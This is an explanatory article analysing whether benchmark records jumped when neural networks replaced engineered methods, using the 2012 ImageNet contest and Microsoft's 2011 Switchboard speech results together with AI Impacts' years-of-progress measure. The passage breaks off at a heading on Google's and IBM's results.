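# Sudden jumps or steady progress? Benchmark gains when learned methods replaced engineered ones in AI

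## What makes a benchmark gain a jump?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed task, with test data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. The record is the best score any system has reached on it by a given date. Between about 2010 and 2016, neural networks replaced the other kinds of system that had long dominated object recognition in photographs, speech transcription and text translation, and the records seemed to jump each time.

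Whether benchmark scores really jumped when learned methods replaced engineered ones matters to a dispute about how AI will progress. Some people expect AI to improve abruptly at some point on the way to human-level ability, others expect steady progress, and both cite the history of technology as evidence. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) grew out of that disagreement and collects cases in which a technology may have leapt ahead. The group's method for measuring leaps is the most explicit one available.

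A jump is a gain well beyond what the earlier trend predicted for that date. Identifying one therefore means choosing a score to follow and a trend to extend, and both choices involve more judgement than is apparent from a plot of falling error rates.

### Engineered and learned methods

For decades, building a pattern-recognition system required "careful engineering and considerable domain expertise", according to *Deep learning*, a review in *Nature* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Most of that expertise went into the feature extractor, the part that turns raw pixels or sound into numbers a classifier can use. In an engineered method, people design the main features or rules, even if they fit some parts to data. A learned method, usually a neural network, learns its features from data.

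*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2012 entries to the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Some entries used hand-designed features, and the winner used learned ones. One team computed SIFT features, a hand-designed summary of the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch of a picture. It combined the features from all the patches into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and fitted a linear classifier to it. The winning team trained a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and the network learned its own edge and texture detectors during training.

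In speech recognition, the engineered method was the hidden Markov model, which treats an utterance as a chain of sound states and assigns a probability to each transition between states. A Gaussian mixture model estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each state. This pairing had become dominant by the 1990s, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter in the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Neural alternatives had appeared by about 1990. One of them, the hybrid, kept the hidden Markov model but used a neural network trained to classify speech sounds to supply the probability estimates.

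Phrase-based translation systems used a large table of phrase pairs, each with a probability. *Machine Translation* (2019), a literature review, gives a sample entry that pairs "le chien" with "the dog" at a probability of 0.002. The system split a sentence into phrases, looked up candidate translations, and searched for a probable combination and order. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes the learned alternative as a single network whose parts are tuned together to improve translation quality.

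The boundary between engineered and learned systems is blurry. The probabilities in a phrase table also come from data, but the system is engineered because people decided it should have a phrase table. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that developers had used neural networks as components of phrase-based systems, with some success, before all-neural translation arrived. An "engineered" record may therefore include some learned parts, which makes the changeover harder to date.

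### Top-5 error, word error rate and BLEU

The ImageNet contest ranked systems by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five guesses. The extra guesses make up for incomplete labels. With more than a million images, the organisers could label only one object in each, so a photograph of a strawberry next to an apple might be labelled only "strawberry". A system limited to one guess could then be marked wrong for naming the apple. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried two other rules. One allowed a single guess, and the other penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three rules put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used top-5 error alone. But rules that produce the same order can still produce different gaps between entries, so the size of a jump can depend on the rule used.

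Speech researchers use the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "the boat left the harbour at noon" and the recogniser outputs "the old boat left a harbour noon". The output has an extra "old", "a" in place of "the", and no "at". Three errors in seven spoken words give a WER of 42.9%. The rate can be much higher in real conversation. *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives an example from a recorded telephone call with ten errors in 13 spoken words, a rate of 76.9%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. A recogniser that turned the one word "no" into "I know her" would score 300%.

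Before counting, evaluators usually tidy both texts, for example by treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same and standardising every "um" and "err". Two published rates are comparable only if the evaluators tidied their texts in the same way.

A sentence can have many correct translations, so BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human reference translations. It calculates the share of the machine translation's single words that also appear in the references, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into one score, usually from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and lowers the score if the output is too short. For example, if the machine translation is "the dog sat on the mat" and the reference is "the dog lay on the mat", five of the six single words match, as do three of the five two-word sequences, one of the four three-word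 sequences and none of the three four-word sequences. Because one share is zero, the combined score is also zero, even though only one word is wrong. A BLEU score for one sentence therefore means little, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

Reports of progress also differ in whether they give a gain in absolute or relative terms. If an error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the absolute gain is 10 points. The relative reduction, which is the share of the previous error that the new system removes, is a quarter. A fall from 8% to 6% is also a relative reduction of a quarter, but an absolute gain of only 2 points. The choice of scale can therefore decide whether a gain looks like a jump. The scale also matters because equal absolute gains may not be equally hard to achieve. In a note in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts says it expected cutting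 error from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. BLEU has no good equivalent of the relative reduction, because 100 is not a realistic ceiling, even for a second human translator working well.

### Level shifts, slope changes and gaps in the record

A level shift is a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old pace. If the record error on a benchmark falls by one point a year, and a new method removes six extra points at once without changing that rate, the field moves six years ahead of the old trend and stays there. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace of progress. If the new method instead made the error fall by two points a year, with no initial step, the gain over the old trend would be only one point after the first year. It would reach six points after six years and keep growing, so a slope change can matter more than a level shift without ever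 producing a startling result.

Medical statisticians have a standard model for telling the two apart, the interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. In the form that Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, use, it reads:

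score at time t = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D

Here T is the date of the change, and D is 0 before T and 1 after it. The starting level is a, the pace before T is b, the level shift is c, and the slope change is d. A level shift and a slope change may both occur. The line a + b × t, extended past T, is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the old trend had continued.

In the smoking study, Lopez Bernal and colleagues analysed 59 months of hospital admissions and found a level change, an 11% drop in admissions for acute heart trouble. Benchmarks rarely have anywhere near that much data. Even with long series, the result can depend on the statistical method. Turner and colleagues re-analysed 190 published series, typically of about 40 points each, with six methods. Depending on which two methods they compared, the methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4%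 to 25% of cases. Three or four results from an annual contest are too few for regression to settle whether a gain was a jump.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn that analysts should decide which shape they expect before they look at the outcome, because choosing it afterwards makes them more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. This is hardly possible for the famous AI results, because the dates became famous as a result of the scores.

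On the day of a new record, a level shift and the start of a faster trend can look identical, and only later records show which one occurred. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record that AI Impacts puts 19 years ahead of the trend, and the average yearly gain then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. *The search for discontinuities*, an essay on the same collection of cases, similarly treats the first great Egyptian pyramid as the start of a spurt that took the tallest structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century. After that, no one built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

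A curve can also look jagged when progress is steady. If the error falls by a point every year but researchers run the test only every fifth year, the plot shows drops of five points with nothing in between. Epoch AI, a research institute, fits level shifts and slope changes to the results of current models. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, so in one version of the analysis the researchers drew straight lines between successive records instead of holding each record flat until the next.

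### Years of prior progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump in years:

years of prior progress = (new score − predicted score) / yearly gain

The predicted score is the last record plus the yearly gain for every year since. AI Impacts instead divides the progress since the last record by the yearly gain and then subtracts the years that have passed, which gives the same result. In its illustration, a measure stands at 600 units, grows by 2 units a year and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The subtraction accounts for long gaps between records, so if a century passes without a new record and a century's worth of progress then arrives at once, the jump is zero.

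AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calculates the yearly gain using only the first and last points of the period its researchers judge to be the current trend. It tests a point for a jump only if there are at least two earlier points. When progress happened at an unknown time between two dates, it uses the later date. This makes a jump at that point look smaller, but it also makes the trend up to that point look slower, so the next gain looks larger.

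For example, on an invented image benchmark, the record error falls from 30% in year 1 to 26% in year 5, an average of 1 point a year. At that rate, it would be 25% in year 6. A new system reaches 18% that year, which is 7 points better than predicted and equal to 7 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Now suppose the benchmark began only in year 4. The record in year 5 is still 26% and the new system still reaches 18%, but the trend depends entirely on the one earlier score.

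| Record in year 4 | Yearly gain | Predicted for year 6 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.0% | 2.0 points | 24.0% | 3 |
| 27.0% | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 7 |
| 26.4% | 0.4 points | 25.6% | 19 |
| 26.1% | 0.1 points | 25.9% | 79 |
| 26.0% | 0 | 26.0% | undefined |

The same drop can equal 3 or 79 years of earlier progress, depending on a difference of less than two points in a single old result. One strong team skipping the contest in year 4 could account for that difference. In the rows with the slowest earlier progress, chance alone is enough to change the answer. With 100,000 test images and an error near 26%, the random choice of images moves a score by about 0.14 points in either direction, which is more than the yearly gain in the fourth row. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by calling a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established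 trend. For ImageNet in 2012, it had two earlier contests to go on and called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

A fast earlier trend causes the opposite problem. If the best error rate is 26% and has been falling by 2.5 points a year, a perfect system the following year would count as a jump of only 9.4 years on the plain error scale, short of the ten-year threshold. A finding of "less than a ten-year jump" is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress when the benchmark was young and improving quickly.

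### What a gain is compared with

Research papers measure gains against different reference points. A baseline is the system with which a new result is compared, and it may or may not hold the record. A matched baseline has had the same data, tuning effort and test conditions as the new system, so a gain over it reflects the method. A gain over the record means that the field as a whole has advanced, perhaps because of the method or perhaps because someone used more data or computing power. A gain over the trend means that the field advanced sooner than expected, and only later records can show whether the pace changed for good.

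An early result in neural translation was striking for a new kind of method but roughly no gain over the record. Bahdanau and colleagues reported English-to-French quality comparable to that of the best existing phrase-based system. Two years later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* noted that systematic comparisons with large, production-quality phrase-based systems were still lacking.

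The three comparisons can give very different answers about the same system. Say a laboratory's new speech recogniser has a WER of 20%. The laboratory's older method, trained on the same recordings with the same care, gets 27%, so the new one removes 26% of the errors. Compared with last year's record of 22%, set by another group, it removes 9%. If the record had been falling by 1.5 points a year, it would have been expected to reach 20.5% this year, which puts the new system four months ahead of the trend.

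## How large was the 2012 ImageNet drop?

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network won for the first time. By AI Impacts' method, the 2012 drop equals three to six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale used. That estimate is based on only two earlier contests, and another reasonable choice of trend raises it to ten years or more.

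Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 more for checking their systems. They submitted up to five labels for each of 100,000 test images (150,000 in 2010) without seeing the correct labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists eleven teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012.

### Fisher vectors and AlexNet

Engineered methods won the first two contests. The 2010 winner, a team led by NEC Labs, encoded hand-designed features with a relative of sparse coding. Sparse coding describes each patch of an image using a few entries from a fixed list of typical patches. A team from Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) came second that year with Fisher vectors, then won with them in 2011. In 2012, all five teams that lost to the neural network used Fisher vectors.

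Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman describe the method in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*. The system first uses a Gaussian mixture model to sort patches from the training images into, say, 256 overlapping clusters. For a new image, it computes SIFT features on a dense grid of overlapping patches, with 128 numbers per patch. For each cluster, it then averages how far the image's patches lie from the cluster's centre and how widely they spread around it. This produces 128 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 numbers. Because these are averages over the whole image, they hold little information about how the patches fit together into larger shapes.

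The 2012 winner became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, one of its three creators at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of eight layers. The first five are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across their input. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so later layers can respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last three layers combine the results into scores for the 1,000 categories.

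A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise its training images instead of learning general patterns. To prevent this, the team trained it on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph (data augmentation) and switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step (dropout). Training took five to six days on two graphics processors. At test time, the team averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each image.

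### The winning scores from 2010 to 2015

The table gives the lowest top-5 error in each contest, leaving out entries that used outside training data. The 2015 figure comes from *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can show.

| Year | Type of winning method | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
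| 2010 | Engineered | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Engineered | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | Learned | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Learned | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Learned | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | Learned | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

The 15.3% error often reported for AlexNet in the 2012 contest comes from an entry that used extra training data. The official results list two entries from the team, including this one (ImageNet, 2012). Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single network had an error of 18.2%, and that averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two more networks first trained on a much larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

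The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The often-quoted lead of 11 points, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also give, compares systems trained on different amounts of data. With the same data, the lead was 9.8 points. The winning entry in that comparison averaged five networks, which is reasonably fair because the Tokyo team also combined several classifiers. A single network would still have won by 8 points.

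In this task, AlexNet's improvement is about the same whether it is compared with the 2012 runner-up or the 2011 record, because those two scores were close. The choice matters much more in the contest's second task, in which systems had to name an object and draw a box around it. AlexNet's error there was 34.2%, against 50.0% for the runner-up, a relative reduction of 32%. But a University of Amsterdam team had reached 42.5% in 2011 and did not enter the second task in 2012. Compared with that record, the reduction was 20%.

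### Three, four or six years

AI Impacts estimated the earlier trend from the winning errors of 2010 and 2011. The error fell by 2.4 points between those years, so the predicted error for 2012 was 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower, which is about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

The group did not expect error rates to fall in a straight line, so it repeated the calculation on two other scales. On a logarithmic scale, equal relative reductions count as equal progress, so a fall from 28% to 14% counts the same as a fall from 14% to 7%. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of images per mistake, and it gives even more weight to gains at low error rates. The calculation can be reproduced from the rounded scores:

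| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | Yearly gain | Predicted for 2012 | AlexNet | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 0.13 | 4.56 | 4.04 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 0.33 | 4.21 | 6.10 | 5.7 |

All three results fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. On the plain error scale, even a system that made no mistakes would have reached only 9.75 years.

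### How the same scores can give ten years

A trend based on two contests depends heavily on who entered them. NEC did not return in 2011, and the whole 2.4-point gain came from XRCE, which cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8%. If XRCE had not entered, the best score in 2011 would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%. The record would have stayed at NEC's 28.2%, making the yearly gain zero, and AlexNet's jump could not have been expressed as a multiple of that gain.

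XRCE's improvement also shows that large yearly gains were common among engineered systems that were still catching up. The Tokyo group's error rate fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, an average of more than 9 points a year. AlexNet was unusual because it improved on the best previous result by a similar amount.

Engineered methods seemed to have stalled by 2012, when their best score was slightly worse than the year before. A reasonable trend line for them therefore runs from 28.2% error in 2010 to the runner-up's 26.2% in 2012. The yearly gain is only 1 point, and AlexNet is 9.8 points below the line, so the jump equals about 10 years of progress at that rate. It equals about 13 years on the logarithmic scale and about 17 on the reciprocal scale.

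AI Impacts' method uses only results from before the jump. That makes sense for deciding whether people could have predicted a result, but it leaves out the engineered systems scored on the same test as AlexNet. Using the runner-up also has a weakness, because it assumes that the 2010 and 2012 tests were equally hard.

### Was the 2012 test harder?

The organisers treat the years as comparable because the contest always had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. But they replaced 321 categories in 2011, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", that were hard to mark with a box. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, to test finer distinctions. They also collected new test images each year, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the slides that Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) presented at the contest workshop. From 2012 to 2014, however,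 the categories and test images stayed the same.

Several results suggest that the 2012 test was slightly harder than the earlier ones:

- XRCE's error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. Its entry in the official results reports an improvement of about 2% over the previous year's training method, measured on the 2012 validation images.
- Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system on the same images. If this is a relative reduction, the old system would have scored about 32% in 2012, compared with 31.0% the year before.
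- A single AlexNet network scored 17.0% on the 2010 test images and 18.2% on the 2012 validation images.

The 2010 and 2011 tests seem to have been about equally hard. XRCE's team won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and also published a result of 25.7% on the 2010 test images. The dog breeds are a likely cause of the change in 2012, though none of these comparisons isolates their effect.

If the 2012 test was 1.2 points harder, as the AlexNet scores suggest, the two estimates are closer together. AlexNet's 16.4% error rate would have been about 15.2% on the older tests, which raises AI Impacts' figure on the plain scale from 2.9 to 3.4 years. The runner-up's 26.2% would have been 25.0%, so engineered methods would have been improving by 1.6 points a year instead of 1, which reduces the other estimate from ten years of progress to about six.

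Chance in the choice of test images matters far less. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much the error rates would vary across different samples of images. Their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

ImageNet's category-by-category comparison found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so its win did not depend on a few favourable ones. AlexNet's largest lead was 52 percentage points, on weasels, while the runner-up's largest lead was 6 points, on categories such as fountains and jigsaw puzzles.

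The best way to avoid the problem of changing tests is to compare systems on the same images. The organisers later released the labels for the 2010 test, and Krizhevsky and colleagues used it for most of their experiments. AlexNet's error on that test was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published Fisher-vector system, a relative reduction of 34%. Repeated testing on public labels could have inflated this gain, but probably not by much, because AlexNet also succeeded on the 2012 test, whose labels were secret.

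The 2010 images also provide a consistent trend: 28.2% for the contest winner in 2010, 25.7% for Fisher vectors in 2011 and 17.0% for AlexNet in 2012. The same sources give errors for a single guess, which were 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%. Applying the same formula to both sets of scores gives the following years of prior progress:

| Scoring rule on the 2010 test images | Plain error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
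|---|---|---|---|
| Five guesses | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| One guess | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

On the plain scale, allowing only one guess nearly doubles the jump, because engineered systems had been improving more slowly by that measure.

Rankings have been more stable than scores in the later studies that Freiesleben and Zezulka review. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, well-known systems scored 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. When experts gave images more than one correct label where appropriate, the differences between systems shrank. AlexNet's lead over the engineered systems of its day is therefore much more certain than any exact number of years of progress it equalled.

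### A level shift and a slope change

In the three years after 2012, the record error fell by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 points, or 29%, 43% and 47% of the remaining error. Two of these relative reductions were larger than AlexNet's own. If AlexNet had caused only a level shift, the record error would have gone back to falling by about 2.4 points, or 9% of the remaining error, each year.

The interrupted time series model fitted to the six winning error rates has both a one-off drop in 2012 and a faster decline afterward. On the plain scale, the one-off drop is about 7 points, and the yearly decline rises from 2.4 to 4.3 points. On the logarithmic scale, the one-off drop is about a quarter, and the yearly decline rises from 9% to 40%. Only two results predate 2012, so these numbers describe the curve but don't measure the uncertainty in the earlier pace.

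On the logarithmic scale, the faster pace after 2012 made a bigger difference than the jump itself. The record was 4 years ahead of the old trend in 2012 and 18 years ahead by 2015. On the plain scale, the lead grew only from 3 years to 5, partly because there was little error left to remove.

The change of pace is also better supported than the jump in one respect. The results for 2012, 2013 and 2014 all come from the same test images, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the fall in error from 16.4% to 6.7%. Repeated use of one test can make systems look better than they are, because researchers keep the ideas that happen to suit it. But when researchers rebuilt the test, the newer and more accurate systems lost less accuracy than the older ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka would expect the opposite if repeated use were the main problem.

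Part of the faster progress may have come from more people working on the problem rather than from the learned method itself, and the two effects are hard to separate. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, up from six in 2012, and the great majority of the 2013 and 2014 entrants used convolutional networks. AlexNet's success was probably one reason more teams joined.

### How much better could Fisher vectors get?

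AlexNet had advantages besides its learned features. For example, it used data augmentation, which also works with engineered features. The Fisher-vector systems of 2012 were therefore strong competitors but not matched baselines.

In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested how much this mattered on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller benchmark with about 10,000 images and 20 kinds of object. Systems are scored by mean average precision, which reaches its maximum of 100 when the images that contain an object are all ranked above those that do not. The researchers computed Fisher vectors from the same cropped and mirrored images they gave the networks, and used the same kind of linear classifier for both.

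| System | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Medium-sized network | 77.0 | 79.9 |

Augmentation improved both methods by about 3 points, so the gap hardly changed. Other refinements raised the Fisher-vector score from 61.7 in the same group's 2011 set-up to 65.4. The network's lead of about 12 points includes the benefit of outside data as well as learned features, because the researchers had already trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher-vector system learned only from the much smaller PASCAL set.

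In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues considerably narrowed the gap with AlexNet on ImageNet, without using augmentation. Their improved version of ordinary Fisher vectors had an error of 23.6% on the 2010 test images, down from 25.7% for the earlier system. They then added a second layer, which computed Fisher vectors for many small regions and used them as the features for another Fisher vector. This reduced the error to 20.8%. AlexNet's error on the same images was 17.0%, or 18.3% without averaging over ten crops.

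The better single-layer version reduced the gap to AlexNet from 8.7 points to 6.6, and adding the second layer reduced it to 3.8, or to 2.5 if neither system averages over crops. The second layer was only partly engineered, because people designed its structure and the SIFT and colour features beneath it, but the system used the image labels to learn which information to pass on. The result suggests that having several layers was an important part of AlexNet's advantage, whether or not those layers formed a neural network.

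Engineered entries also improved in the 2013 contest. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an entry from the National University of Singapore that used a "traditional framework" and had 22.4% error, nearly 4 points better than the best engineered system on the same test images a year earlier. The Tokyo group, still using Fisher vectors, improved from 26.2% to 24.4%. Some teams that built networks did worse. One entry with five convolutional and three further layers, like AlexNet, had 25.2% error. A team at Berkeley that carefully reproduced AlexNet, apart from its colour augmentation, reached 19.2% with a single network. Much of the gain evidently depended on how well a team built and trained its network.

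These results make the apparent stall of engineered methods in 2012 look temporary. A straight line from 28.2% error in 2010 to 22.4% in 2013 falls by 1.9 points a year and passes through 24.3% in 2012. AlexNet was about four years ahead of that line on the plain scale, which is closer to AI Impacts' three years than to the ten years based on the runner-up. The comparison uses hindsight, and the 2013 teams had seen AlexNet win, which may have motivated them.

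Learned methods were improving even faster. The winning network's error fell to 11.7% in 2013, so the gap between the winning network and the best engineered entry grew from 9.8 points to 10.7.

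## How much of the 2011 Switchboard speech drop was new?

A year before AlexNet, researchers at Microsoft reported that a deep neural network had cut the word error rate in transcribing phone calls by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5% (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*). The engineered and learned systems trained on the same recordings, so the comparison tests the method better than the 2012 ImageNet contest does. The result was not a record, because engineered systems with more training speech and computing time had been at least as accurate on the same calls since 2004. The record error rate began to fall quickly only after 2011.

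The training speech came from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. The Microsoft team developed its systems on Switchboard calls from a 2000 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which served as the development set. The headline scores come from a different collection, Fisher, in which pairs of paid volunteers discussed a set topic. Fisher calls made up about half of NIST's 2003 test.

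### The part that the network replaced

Speech recognisers at the time cut the sound into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers (39 in Microsoft's older system). People had designed this calculation to keep the information that distinguishes speech sounds and discard the rest.

Neighbouring sounds affect how a sound is pronounced, so the hidden Markov model had a separate version of each sound for each pair of neighbours, called a triphone. Each triphone had three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Many triphones are rare, so similar states shared their parameters, which left 9,304 distinct states. For each one, a mixture of 40 Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves estimated how likely a given slice of sound would be in that state. A separate language model, based on counts of three-word sequences,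 estimated how probable each string of words was. The recogniser then searched for the words that maximised:

P(sound | words) × P(words)

Seide and colleagues replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Their network took in a slice of sound together with the five slices on either side, passed them through seven layers of 2,048 units, and estimated the probability of each of the 9,304 states. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, which is the reverse, so the team converted one into the other with Bayes' rule:

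P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) / P(state) × a constant

The language model and the rest of the recogniser stayed the same. The network's training labels also came from the older system, which had assigned a state to each slice of the training speech.

The new network was deeper than the hybrids of the 1990s and, unlike them, predicted triphone states directly. Researchers had long assumed there were too many of these states for a network to handle.

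### A one-third reduction without a record

In a follow-up paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues at Microsoft give more detailed results, including scores for their best older system. That system was trained on nearly seven times as much speech and used speaker adaptation, which adjusts the recogniser to each voice. Adaptation usually requires several passes over a recording, because the system needs a rough transcript first.

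| System | Training speech | Speaker adaptation | Development set | Fisher test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | No | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Deep network | 309 hours | No | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Deep network | 309 hours | Yes | 15.5% | 16.9% |
| Gaussian mixtures, several passes | 2,000 hours | Yes | 17.1% | 18.6% |

With the same speech and a single pass, the network removed about a third of the errors. It beat the group's own best engineered system by 0.1 points on the Fisher test. With adaptation, it beat that system by 1.7 points, or 9% of the errors, despite having much less speech.

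Other groups' engineered systems were better than Microsoft's. Seide and colleagues cite error rates of 17% to 18% on newer but similar tests, from systems described in 2006. A system from BBN Technologies, an American research company, allows a more direct comparison. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports 17.9% on the Fisher half of the 2003 test for an intermediate version, before the company added its best training methods.

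IBM did better still. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports a 16.1% error rate for IBM's 2004 system on the whole 2003 test, including the harder Switchboard half. The paper gives no separate figure for the Fisher calls, but BBN's error rate was about a sixth lower on those calls than on the whole test. If the same was true for IBM, its error rate on the Fisher calls was about 13%, well below the deep network's 16.9% with adaptation.

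The single-pass comparison also left out the later passes, which gave the best engineered systems much of their accuracy. On the 2003 test, IBM's system had an error rate of 28.0% after its first pass and 16.1% after its last, so the later passes removed more than 40% of the errors. They also slowed the system, which took up to ten times the length of the recording to transcribe it. A network that came close to such systems in one pass was a practical advance even without setting a record, although training it took about 30 days.

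### Where the gain came from

Seide and colleagues added the network's features one at a time and measured the error after each step. On the development set, the results were:

| System | Error rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | |
| One hidden layer, one slice of sound | 26.0% | +2.4 |
| One hidden layer, with neighbouring slices | 22.4% | −3.6 |
| Seven hidden layers | 17.1% | −5.3 |
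| Training labels updated using the network | 16.4% | −0.7 |
| Smallest weights removed | 16.1% | −0.3 |

Replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a shallow network that takes in a longer stretch of sound accounts for 1.2 of the 7.5 points gained, or 16%. Going from one layer to seven accounts for 71%, and the last two steps account for 13%. The shares are similar on the Fisher test set.

Depth lowered the error rate without making the network much larger. The seven-layer network had about 45 million weights, almost the same as the one-layer network. A network with a single layer of about 16,000 units still had a word error rate of 22.1%. The Gaussian system had fewer parameters, 29 million, but adding more Gaussian curves had not improved it under the basic form of training.

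These shares depend on the order of the steps and on what the first network already included. Even the one-layer network predicted the 9,304 triphone states directly, so the table can't show how much that choice contributed. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint survey by four research groups, attributes most of the gain to using neighbouring slices and modelling these states. In the Microsoft results, depth made the largest difference, but the two accounts are compatible if a deep network was needed to make full use of the slices and states.

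Pretraining, the technique that had revived interest in deep networks, contributed little here. It sets a network's initial weights one layer at a time, before any training on labels. It lowered the error by nearly 2 points in networks with two or three layers, but by only 0.3 points in networks with seven.

The development set may be a flawed test because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, in other calls. The network's relative gain was about the same on the Fisher test, which has no such overlap.

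### How much engineering did the baseline have?

The size of the gain also depends on how many standard engineering steps the older system used. Seide and colleagues applied the same steps to both kinds of system on the development set. The first step is a projection that compresses the features while keeping the speech sounds distinct. For the Gaussian system, this step also included discriminative training, which adjusts the model to favour the correct words over likely mistakes. The second step corrects for the length of the speaker's vocal tract, and the third makes a further adjustment for each speaker. The deep-network scores do not include the last two improvements in the previous table.

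| Steps included | Gaussian mixtures | One-layer network | Seven-layer network | Seven layers vs Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic features | 28.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 41% fewer errors |
| Projection and discriminative training | 23.6% | 24.2% | 17.1% | 28% fewer |
| Vocal tract correction | 21.5% | 22.5% | 16.8% | 22% fewer |
| Further speaker adaptation | 20.4% | 21.5% | 16.4% | 20% fewer |

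The hand-designed steps improved the engineered system by 8.3 points and the deep network by only 0.6. The network had evidently learned much of what people had built in. For example, correcting for vocal tract length hardly helped it on these calls, which surprised the researchers. A network with only one hidden layer ended up less accurate than the engineered system.

A researcher could truthfully report an error reduction of 41% or 20% from this one experiment. Seide and colleagues reject the 41% figure because the projection and discriminative training were well-understood standard techniques. With the network's last two improvements, the error rate in the fully adapted comparison falls from 20.4% to 15.5%. That 24% reduction is the best estimate of the matched gain. It may still be slightly too high, because Microsoft's description of its baseline includes nothing like IBM's most useful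 technique of 2004, a learned correction to the hand-designed features that removed about 7% of IBM's errors.

### Google's and IBM's results

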